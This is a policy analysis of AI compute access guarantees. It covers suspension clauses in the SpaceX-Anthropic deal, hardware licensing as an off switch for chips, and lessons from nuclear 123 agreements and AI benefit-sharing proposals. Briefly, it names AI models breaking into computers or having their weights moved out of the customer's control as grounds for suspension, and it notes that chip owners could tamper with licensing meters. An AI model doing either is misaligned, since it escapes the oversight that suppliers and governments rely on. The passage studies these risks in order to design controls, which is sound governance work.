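Oversight is weak if nobody can end access. An evaluator that finds a serious danger can warn people about it, but someone else has to be able to stop the access. Customers worry about this power because a supplier that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off an honest one during a price dispute. An access guarantee gives them little protection if the supplier can end access at will.

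Anthropic's contracts for computing power differ widely in how easily a party can withdraw. Neither party can cancel its equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom unless there is a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its agreements with SpaceX let either party leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, without giving a reason. The Broadcom leases are more reliable, but they leave the supplier little room to respond to a danger that the contract doesn't list as a default.

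Anthropic has a "non-cancelable" commitment to pay Microsoft $31.4 billion, which it can end only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. That term limits Anthropic's right to stop paying, but does not cover whether Microsoft may suspend a customer that misuses its services. A long commitment to pay guarantees access only if the supplier also commits to provide it.

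### The parts of a suspension clause

A suspension clause lets a party pause or end access when a stated event, the trigger, occurs. Both parties should be able to recognise the trigger, such as a refused inspection or a model breaking into computers without permission. A vaguer trigger, such as "a threat to safety", would leave the parties arguing over its meaning during an emergency. A refusal to provide information should always be a trigger, since otherwise a recipient could avoid suspension by hiding the evidence.

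How much evidence the clause should require depends on how drastic the response is. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that suspension would prevent, and *C* the customer's loss if the alarm is false. Suspension is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, so *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be $1 billion and a one-day pause costs the customer $10 million, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify the pause. If full withdrawal costs $500 million, the chance has to exceed 33%. Nobody will know these figures precisely, but a clause can still allow a short pause on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for termination.

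The agreement also needs to set out who decides whether to suspend access. A supplier can act within minutes but has a stake in the dispute, while a court is more neutral but much slower. The clause can combine speed with neutrality by letting the supplier pause access for a few days, after which access resumes unless an independent panel has confirmed the pause. If the pause didn't end automatically, the supplier's decision would remain in force whenever the panel failed to reach its own.

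Notice gives an honest customer time to correct the problem or move elsewhere. Suppose a hospital group stores 1,000 terabytes of scans and can send one gigabit per second. Moving them takes:

8 × 10^15 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 93 days

So 90 days' notice would be slightly too short, even if the group had a new provider ready on the first day. A dishonest customer could use the same period to finish the forbidden work or remove the evidence. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the press revealing them. The clause should therefore let the supplier act first in an emergency and explain within hours, and require both sides to preserve records.

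The supplier rarely has to cut off all access. It can stop one job, block one version of a model, or bar new training while existing models continue to serve users. Commercial contracts already use partial remedies for ordinary failures. According to capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, if SpaceX misses a delivery date in its contract with Google, Google can leave the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee.

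A suspended customer needs a quick appeal and a written list of what it must do to regain access. Without the list, the supplier could keep adding demands. The suspension clause also has to protect people who depend on the customer. A hospital that uses the customer's software to read scans has done nothing wrong, and a sudden stop could injure patients. The supplier can keep a fixed amount of computing power running for such services until they move elsewhere. The amount has to be fixed, or a customer could use one hospital contract to keep its whole business running.

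### SpaceX's supply of compute to Anthropic

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing power from its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX also develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude, because it acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier that year. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". According to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), the press release did not mention such a right, and it was unclear whether the contract did.

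The companies' securities filings have not settled whether the contract includes a right that depends on harm. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, summarizes the agreements and mentions only a right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus also describe only the notice right. A summary can omit terms, so the contract may still contain a harm-based right, but the public evidence for it is Musk's post.

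The price and duration are much clearer, although both companies have revised their disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported the latest.

| Filing | Price | Duration | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20, 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June | Through May 2029 | Either party, on 90 days' notice |
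| SpaceX, June 1, 2026 | The same | The same | The same, but only after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October 26, 2026, amended November 10 | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, up to $120.5 billion in total | Into 2029 | None until January and March 2027, then either party on 90 days' written notice |

Anthropic will reach the $120.5 billion ceiling only if neither company leaves early. If either company gave notice on the day each initial period expired, the agreements would end in about late April and late June 2027. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts, Anthropic does not plan to continue past mid-2027.

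During the initial periods, a harm clause could be SpaceX's only way to leave if Anthropic keeps to the contract. Once those periods expire, SpaceX can leave for any reason, so the clause would mainly let it act faster than 90 days.

Ninety days' notice is too slow for an emergency but very short for replacing a data center. SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as an industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data center online, and Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX says it started the first cluster of Colossus II in 91 days, which is still one day longer than the notice it must give. Anthropic would therefore have to find capacity that already exists. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Anthropic used the SpaceX capacity to raise usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for developers who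 build on its Opus models. Those customers might be among the first to lose service.

SpaceX accepted a costlier exit in its deal with Cursor, a maker of programming software. SpaceX supplies compute to Cursor and has an option to buy the company. If SpaceX ends the option agreement, it owes Cursor $10 billion in fees. These fees relate to a possible takeover, but a similar fee could make a compute guarantee more reliable without making it irrevocable. The supplier would owe a large fee if it withdrew for its own convenience, but nothing if an independent panel found a real danger.

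### Testing the phrase "harm humanity"

Musk's phrase is far too vague to serve as a trigger. It could cover only a model that acts on its own, or also a model that helps a criminal. "Humanity" might mean the whole species, or the patients of one hospital that hackers have shut down. Musk's own usage is broader still. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that in February 2026 he accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil". A supplier with that view could treat a biased answer as grounds for taking back a data center. The phrase is also too narrow in one respect. Read literally, "engages in" covers only an AI that has already begun to do damage, so SpaceX could not act on a test showing that a model was about to become dangerous.

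Musk's post does not mention evidence, and SpaceX would probably have little of its own, since usage records do not show what a model is doing. The post leaves the decision to SpaceX, mentions no step short of reclaiming the compute, and provides no appeal or way to regain access. Musk did promise in May not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, but he was discussing an ordinary end to the lease.

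SpaceX's position as a competitor is the bigger problem. It trained Grok 5 at Colossus II, and it told investors in its prospectus that the agreements allow it to take capacity back for its own projects. Musk has said the same about a shortage of compute. An accusation of harm could therefore weaken a rival and free hundreds of thousands of chips for Grok. In July 2026 Musk pledged never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", as Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* reports, but Anthropic would be unwise to rely on this. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than Musk himself, because Musk "can change his mind", though Munster put the chance that the deal would survive two years at 80%.

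SpaceX also has a reason to overlook real harm. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX may not look very hard for a danger if finding one would mean losing that revenue. An independent decision-maker would help with both problems.

### A model clause

The following clause is invented for illustration. It replaces "actions that harm humanity" with terms that a panel could apply.

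1. The supplier may seek suspension if a model running on the supplied compute has caused, or will probably cause within 30 days: (a) death or serious injury to ten or more people; (b) an outage of at least a day at a hospital, power grid or water system; or (c) an unauthorised transfer of the model's weights outside the customer's control. Opinions or bias in a model's answers are not grounds for suspension.
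2. The supplier must send its evidence to the customer and to three experts whom both parties chose at signing. No expert may have a financial interest in either party or in another AI developer.
3. The experts hear the customer and decide by majority within ten days. They must order the mildest step that will contain the danger: stopping one job or model, reducing the customer's compute, or suspending all of it. They may end the agreement only if the customer fails to remove the danger within 60 days.
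4. If serious harm could occur before the experts decide, the supplier may stop the job or model concerned at once. The stop lapses after 72 hours unless the experts extend it.
5. The supplier must keep an agreed amount of compute running for listed hospitals and emergency services, unless they are the source of the danger.
6. Access resumes within 24 hours after the experts find that the danger has passed. Either party may appeal a decision to an arbitrator within ten days, but the decision applies in the meantime.
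7. The customer continues to pay during a suspension, and the supplier may not use the idle compute for itself. If the experts find that the supplier had no reasonable grounds, it must refund the fees and compensate the customer.

The last paragraph deals with SpaceX's conflicting interests by ensuring that it would neither gain chips for Grok from a false accusation nor lose rent by reporting a real danger. Three days at full capacity cost Anthropic about $310 million, so the refund would be large enough to discourage a careless accusation.

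The clause's figure of ten people is arbitrary, and an attack over the internet may be over long before anyone can gather evidence. SpaceX would still know little about Anthropic's work, so the contract would also need to require Anthropic to report incidents to the experts. The 90-day right to leave is a larger problem, because SpaceX could lose its case before the experts and give notice the next day. The parties would have to lengthen that notice to perhaps a year, or attach a fee to it, for the clause to protect Anthropic much.

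### Technical means of ending access

A supplier with a right to suspend access also needs a practical way to enforce it. The supplier can close a cloud account, stop maintaining equipment that the recipient owns, or sell chips that need periodic authorization to keep running and withhold that authorization.

| Method | Readiness | Speed | Danger of abuse | Danger of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
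| Ending cloud access | In routine use | Minutes to hours | High, because the supplier can act alone | The customer's models and data may remain on the supplier's machines |
| Withholding updates and repairs | Possible now | Months or years | Moderate, because the customer has time to respond | Unrepaired security flaws make the customer's models easier to steal |
| Chips that need authorization | Mostly at the research stage | When the current authorization runs out | Very high, because one organization could stop every chip | Stolen chips stop working, unless the thief also gets the authorization key |

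Cloud access is the easiest kind of access to end because the supplier controls the machines. That control creates a risk of theft when the supplier is a competitor. SpaceX's prospectus confirms that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, but ownership does not prevent a supplier from copying them. A contract should let the customer encrypt its weights and erase them before the supplier takes the machines back, even while the customer's access is suspended.

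Withholding updates and repairs is a weak way to stop someone. If 5% of a recipient's chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have 77% after five years:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Withholding security updates is also dangerous, because the recipient can keep running a powerful model on machines that are increasingly easy to break into. Suppliers should probably withhold new features and spare parts but continue to send security fixes. Physically recovering the chips would be more effective, and nuclear suppliers sometimes reserve the right to take back their material, but recovery depends on the host's cooperation.

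Chips that need authorization would give a supplier much more control over hardware it no longer holds. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. The licence here is a small digital file and has nothing to do with an export licence. It works in four steps:

1. The licence provider issues a file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. The file carries the chip's identity, a serial number and the provider's digital signature.
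2. The chip checks the signature and its own identity, and rejects any licence it has used before.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the provider can stop a recipient. The 10,000-chip cluster from the compute accounting example, with 30 days' worth of licences, could do this much work after the provider decided to stop renewing them:

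10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

This is enough to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Weekly licences would cut the figure to about 2.4 × 10^24, but a week of delivery problems could then shut down an honest customer.

Parts of the technology already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some processors, and many computers will not start if their basic software lacks a valid signature. But these features mostly do not have to withstand an owner determined to defeat them. The owner of an AI chip could tamper with the meter, bypass the slowdown or attack the chip while its power is off. Engineers have designed enclosures that erase a chip's keys when opened, but much of that work concerns small, low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling.

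False alarms are another difficulty. If each chip's enclosure raised a false alarm once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would still have nearly three a day. One stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, while the number of chips without those changes keeps growing. They treat licensing as an option for less trusted recipients or greater risks, which seems right.

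### Coercion and shared control

Recipients have good reason to fear this power. A supplier's government could threaten to cut off a country's chip supply during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The shutdown of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026 showed that even a willing supplier cannot guarantee access if its government orders otherwise. American companies have a similar fear. According to CNA, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and compete with it, have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

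A recipient that expects its supplier to coerce it will try to avoid depending on that supplier. It may buy chips without controls, stockpile them or turn to a rival supplier, all of which reduce oversight. A supplier that gives up some of its power over the off switch may therefore persuade more recipients to accept one.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest researching systems in which several parties jointly issue licences. Suppose that the supplier's government, the recipient's government and a third party each hold a key, and that each makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. The number of keys required to renew a licence determines which errors are likely.

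| Keys needed to renew a licence | Chance of wrongly stopping a safe recipient | Chance of wrongly renewing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One key, with a single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree on a suspension would probably work best if they decided independently, since it would reduce both wrongful suspensions and failures to suspend. In a serious dispute, however, the supplier's government will probably want to stop the chips and the recipient's will want to keep them running, which leaves the decision to the third party. The arrangement then depends on that third party, and two rival governments may not be able to agree on one.

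A shared decision also takes time. The supplier's government will object that it may know about a danger from secret intelligence that it cannot show to a panel, and that it should not have to keep supplying an enemy because a neutral expert is unconvinced. These objections are strong for chips sold to a hostile state, where refusing the sale is probably wiser than sharing control over suspension. They are much weaker for an ally or a commercial customer, where the supplier can keep the power to suspend access briefly in an emergency and let a neutral panel decide whether the suspension continues.

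Contracts can bind a company to such a panel, but a government could still revoke the export licence. If the government wants buyers to trust the panel, it would have to promise to follow the same procedure, with a narrow exception for war or an immediate attack. The recipient could also hold enough authorizations in reserve to run its hospitals and other essential services for several months, but too few to train a large new model.

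## Access in return for safeguards in nuclear agreements and AI proposals

Nuclear suppliers have traded access for inspections since the 1950s, and US law sets out the terms in unusual detail. A country that wants American reactors, their critical parts or their fuel must first sign a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Safeguards under these agreements are inspections and accounting that confirm peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, carries out most of these safeguards.

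*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that a 123 agreement sets the terms for trade but does not guarantee any. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license each export, so the United States keeps its power to refuse throughout the agreement, which usually lasts 30 years. Google, by contrast, gave up much of its own power to refuse when it signed the Nimbus contract.

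### The nine conditions

Most agreements are with non-nuclear-weapon states, a category that covers every country except the five that tested a bomb before 1967. Such an agreement must contain nine guarantees:

1. Safeguards on the transferred material and equipment continue in perpetuity, even after the agreement ends.
2. The IAEA applies safeguards to all the recipient's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no American supplies.
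3. The recipient uses nothing it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of what it supplied, and of nuclear material produced with it, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
5. The recipient passes nothing on without American consent.
6. The recipient keeps the nuclear material physically secure.
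7. The recipient gets approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material.
8. The recipient gets approval for the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. All these conditions also cover anything the recipient makes or builds with sensitive technology from the United States.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so they need separate consent.

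A separate part of the Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a country that seriously violates its agreement, though the President can waive this requirement. The right of return in the fourth condition applies in fewer cases. A recipient that secretly resold a component would risk its future supplies, but that condition would not entitle the United States to take back the reactor.

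The United States can also give its consent many years ahead. In 1988 it gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, so it could no longer judge each shipment separately. India got narrower terms in 2010, which let it reprocess American-supplied fuel only at two new plants under IAEA safeguards. Any further plant needs a new arrangement, which must be submitted to Congress. The Indian terms are the better model for chips, because a supplier could approve large training runs at one inspected site without approving them everywhere.

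### Review by Congress

The President must send each agreement to Congress with a public assessment of its proliferation risks and a secret annex. Congress then has 90 days to review it, not counting long recesses. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. If the President has exempted the recipient from any condition, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes in favour.

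Congress would find it very hard to stop a standard agreement. The President can veto a resolution blocking the deal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators are enough to save it. Congress has never passed a resolution to block civil nuclear cooperation, according to Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*.

Congress has had more success with laws that add conditions. It approved the first nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the President certified that China met certain nonproliferation terms, which no President did until 1998. Chip deals face no equivalent review. BIS freed G42 from its licence conditions in July 2026 by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress.

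### How Saudi Arabia bargained the conditions down

The nine conditions are a minimum, and negotiators can add to them. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It also agreed to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. American officials called this the "gold standard", but other countries resisted it. Taiwan later accepted a legally binding ban on enrichment, while Mexico and Vietnam made only political commitments to buy their fuel abroad, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

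The Additional Protocol widens the IAEA's inspection powers. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors are mostly limited to facilities and activities that the government has declared. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a government could run a weapons program outside these limits. The 1997 protocol lets inspectors ask for more information and visit other places, including undeclared ones. It was in force in 146 countries by September 2026.

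The United States spent more than a decade asking Saudi Arabia to accept both the protocol and a ban on enrichment. The two governments declared their negotiations complete in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), and signed an agreement in July 2026 that contains neither requirement.

The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, analysed the text after it reached Congress. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant with American technology could enrich to 5% uranium-235 and, after a second study, to 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, so a limit of 20% sounds safe. But most of the work comes early, because natural uranium contains so little uranium-235.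 Engineers measure this work by the masses of product, waste and feed (*P*, *T*, *F*) and the share of uranium-235 in each (*p*, *t*, *f*):

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

For one kilogram of 90% uranium, made from natural uranium with 0.3% left in the waste, the total is about 193 units.

| Starting material | Work already done | Work left to reach 90% |
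|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0 | 193 units |
| Enriched to 5% | 150 units (78%) | 43 units |
| Enriched to 20% | 177 units (92%) | 16 units |

A government that broke the agreement with a stock of uranium enriched to 20% would have little more than a third as much enrichment work left to reach weapons grade as one with a stock enriched to 5%. Inspectors would have correspondingly less time to notice and respond.

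A separate safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. It gives the IAEA access to "covered sites", the places where Saudi Arabia carries out enrichment and other sensitive work under the American deal. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site, and may take environmental samples there. Saudi Arabia must also send the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. If a visit does not resolve a question, the two governments must consult the agency, but the agreement does not seem to give inspectors a right to visit other locations. It also appears not to cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does on its own.

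### The arguments over the Saudi deal

The administration defends the deal mainly as a response to competition. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia, KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* reports. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also promises exports, jobs and the "highest standards" of nonproliferation. The deal does contain every term the Atomic Energy Act requires, since the Act does not require the protocol or a ban on enrichment.

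Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, supports the inspection terms. He told reporters in September that the agency's powers over sensitive activities would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. In November he called the outcome "very satisfactory", and the IAEA's board approved the text. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reports that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general, a post he cannot win against American opposition.

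Critics worry mainly about what might happen at sites in Saudi Arabia that the deal doesn't cover. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that the country would build a bomb if Iran did, and the centrifuges used to enrich uranium are easy to hide. Even if Grossi is right that inspectors will see enough at the covered sites, the deal would do little to help them find a secret one. This seems the strongest objection, because a government that wanted a weapon would have good reason to build it where the IAEA had no right to look.

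The competition argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors, so it can buy them without American help. Russia and China already cooperate with it on nuclear energy but have not supplied it with enrichment technology. Guidelines that both countries accept discourage such transfers, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor. The United States might have won reactor contracts without opening a path to enrichment.

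Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. This could protect the technology while relations were good, but in a serious dispute Saudi Arabia might seize the plant. American-run data centers in the region face the same risk.

The Saudi civilian nuclear deal will take effect after December 14, 2026 unless both chambers of Congress vote to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Congressional aides expected the Senate vote to be close but doubted that opponents could override a veto. The main text is public, but two side letters remain classified.

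Saudi Arabia got better terms than the Emirates by holding out, and other buyers will have noticed. A document attached to the Emirati agreement promises the Emirates terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so they could now ask to reopen their ban on enrichment. A chip supplier that gives one customer an exception should likewise expect its other customers to ask for the same.

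### The fuel bank as a supply guarantee

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad may worry that a supplier will cut it off over a political quarrel. The IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in 2010 to ease this fear and weaken the case for national enrichment plants. Donors pledged about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through a non-profit group. The bank is in Kazakhstan and received its first uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the core of one large reactor.

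A country can buy from the bank only if it meets three conditions. Its supply must have failed in exceptional circumstances, with no replacement available on the market or from another government. The IAEA must have found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and the board must have no open safeguards issue about the country. The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The buyer pays the market price in advance, so that the bank can restock, and accepts limits on enriching, reprocessing or passing on the uranium. It does not have to give up enrichment in general.

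Under this design, a country that loses its supply because of a trade dispute can turn to the bank, but one that loses it for diverting uranium cannot. The condition about open issues is a weak point, because governments on the board could raise an issue to block a rival. The bank is also small, and no country bought from it in its first five years of operation. It may still have reassured some buyers, but that is hard to measure.

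A similar bank for computing power could serve customers that lose access for reasons unrelated to safety. It would have to reserve capacity in working data centers instead of storing chips, because chips soon become outdated, while uranium keeps for decades.

### AI proposals that tie access to compliance

The closest AI counterpart to this bargain is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposes an alliance led by the United States and other democracies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sets out options for sharing resources, access and profits rather than proposing a treaty.

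Two treaty designs put more weight on enforcement. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organization that would certify whether each country's AI rules meet a common standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that relies on audits of large training runs.

The table compares the nuclear agreements and AI proposals. For the three forms of benefit sharing, the last two columns follow from how each kind of access works, because the parties choose the conditions.

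| Proposal | What it guarantees | What it requires | Who verifies | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Benefits such as subsidised models, computing power or cash | National safety rules and joint limits on non-members | International experts, other members and national intelligence agencies | Expulsion and loss of advanced chips and models |
| Shared resources | Chips, cloud credits, data or training | Conditions that the giver attaches | The cloud provider, or inspectors for chips that have shipped | Cloud credits stop, but shipped chips stay |
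| Shared access | Cheaper use of models, or open weights | Terms of use | The supplier of a hosted model, but nobody by default for open weights | Accounts close, but downloaded weights stay |
| Shared profits | Cash or investment | Safety or spending conditions | Financial auditors | Future payments stop |
| Certification treaty | Trade in AI chips and goods made with AI | National rules that meet the standard | The international organization | Members restrict that trade |
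| Audit treaty | No supply of chips or models | Audits above a training threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes can order a pause |

O'Keefe identifies the central difficulty, which is that the benefits must be generous enough to attract members without letting a country collect its chips and model weights and then leave. By this test, rented computing power and hosted models are much better rewards than hardware or weights. Cash is safer still, and Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value its flexibility. But a country that wants its own AI industry may not accept cash instead, since others would still build the systems it uses.

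The price of hosted access also matters. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. For someone in a country with an average annual income of $1,145, the top of the low-income range, that comes to:

20 × 12 ÷ 1,145 ≈ 21% of a year's income

Guaranteed access at the ordinary price would therefore be worth little to most people there. A serious offer would need subsidies or lower local prices.

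*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper hosted by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. These parts would need different checks. An auditor can trace payments, but only someone with technical access can confirm that a recipient has not passed on a dangerous model. Stopping payments would be the easiest response to a breach, because nobody can take back what engineers have learned.

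*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. It suggests that the American government might offer money or monitored access to advanced models to persuade countries to join a coalition on safe AI development. A monitored model can help a country's doctors and engineers without giving its government an independent means to build more dangerous systems. This makes monitored access attractive to a supplier but less attractive to a government that wants independence.

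Chips for Peace could also fail because of its leading members. Members would write the common standards into their own laws, so the plan depends on governments to police their own companies. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with national champions, or develop advanced AI themselves. The other members could not expel the United States as simply as a small importer, because the arrangement depends on its chips.

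### The nine conditions applied to AI

Most of the nine conditions have a plausible AI version, though several lose much of their force.

| Nuclear condition | Version for computing power | Version for model weights | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permanent safeguards | Monitor chips until they are scrap, then the models they trained | Protect the weights for as long as a copy exists | Chips age, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone |
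| 2. Safeguards on all peaceful activity | Inspect every large data center, whoever supplied it | Declare every advanced model | No agency has the power to inspect |
| 3. No weapons or military use | Ban listed uses | Ban listed uses and keep the model's protections | Forbidden work can look like ordinary work |
| 4. Right of return | Take back or disable chips | Delete copies or let their keys expire | Old chips are worth little, and hidden copies survive |
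| 5. Consent to onward transfer | Approve resale, relocation and subletting | Approve each new holder | Remote users never touch the chips, and copying leaves the original in place |
| 6. Physical security | Guard the site and vet staff | Encrypt the weights and limit outgoing data | A thief can steal weights from another country |
| 7. Consent to enrichment | Approve training runs above a threshold | Approve further training | Training is a normal use of AI chips, while most reactor owners never enrich |
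| 8. Approved storage | Approve each large site | Approve each server that holds a copy | A stolen copy fits on a disk |
| 9. Conditions on what the recipient makes | Cover models trained on the chips | Cover models derived from the original | One model can influence thousands of others |

Chips lose value quickly, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. In the US export measure of performance, 1,000 H100s equal only about 293 of the newer B300s:

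1,000 × 15,832 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 293

A right to recover old chips therefore gives the supplier little leverage. The power to refuse the next order is a stronger threat, because a recipient that wants to keep up must keep buying. Permanent monitoring matters more for models than for chips, because models can outlast the chips that trained them.

Nuclear accounting works because stolen material leaves a shortfall at the plant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and its inspectors compare what a plant received with what it shipped and what it still holds. An inventory of model weights would show no shortfall after a theft, because the thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

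AI training also leaves much weaker physical traces than uranium enrichment. Inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles that show how far the operator enriched its uranium, sometimes years later. A chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as it does after recommending videos, so inspectors have to rely on records or on equipment that was already monitoring the cluster during training.

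A test in the Atomic Energy Act would also work well in AI agreements. Before officials approve certain reprocessing of nuclear material, they must consider above all whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the recipient could make a nuclear explosive. In the compute accounting example, a cluster of 10,000 chips needed 29 days to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A quarterly report could arrive two months too late, so the supplier would need at least weekly reports or advance notice of each large run.

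The lack of an international inspectorate for AI may be the hardest gap to fill. The IAEA has legal rights of entry in most of the world, while national AI safety institutes mostly test models that developers choose to share. Governments would not have to wait for a global agency. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint system to account for each other's nuclear material, and two countries that trade in chips could do something similar. This would probably take time, since nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

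### The objection from dependence and unequal rules

A country that accepts conditions in return for access may become more dependent on the supplier and have little say over the rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that suppliers could break their promises after recipients had planned around them, leaving those countries worse off than if they had never joined. Suppliers could also forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use one company's cloud. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) discusses the subject in the context of existing imbalances, particularly the rivalry between the United States and China.

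The nuclear record gives this objection some support. Several of the nine conditions apply only to countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states. India built a bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still obtained an American agreement in 2008, after Congress exempted it from some of the usual requirements. The Emirates accepted stricter terms than Saudi Arabia. These differences reflected bargaining power and strategy at least as much as risk.

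Much of the dependence would exist without any safety conditions, though. A country that buys 10,000 advanced chips unconditionally still relies on a few foreign companies for repairs and replacements. A duty to report dangerous training runs adds little to that reliance, while a promise to buy only from American suppliers adds a lot without improving oversight. The Saudi nuclear agreement contains a commercial term of this kind, a preference for "qualified suppliers" that both governments approve. Suppliers would have a stronger case for safety conditions if they kept sales conditions out of the same agreement.

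Reciprocal duties would answer the complaint about unequal rules more directly. If a recipient must declare its large training runs, the supplier's own developers could declare theirs to the same body. Chips for Peace partly does this, since its first commitment applies to the leading AI countries as well as to newcomers. The five recognised nuclear powers set a partial precedent by adopting versions of the Additional Protocol that cover their civil programs but not their weapons programs. Suppliers will resist equal inspection of their most advanced laboratories, but without it they are asking others to accept inspections that they refuse themselves.

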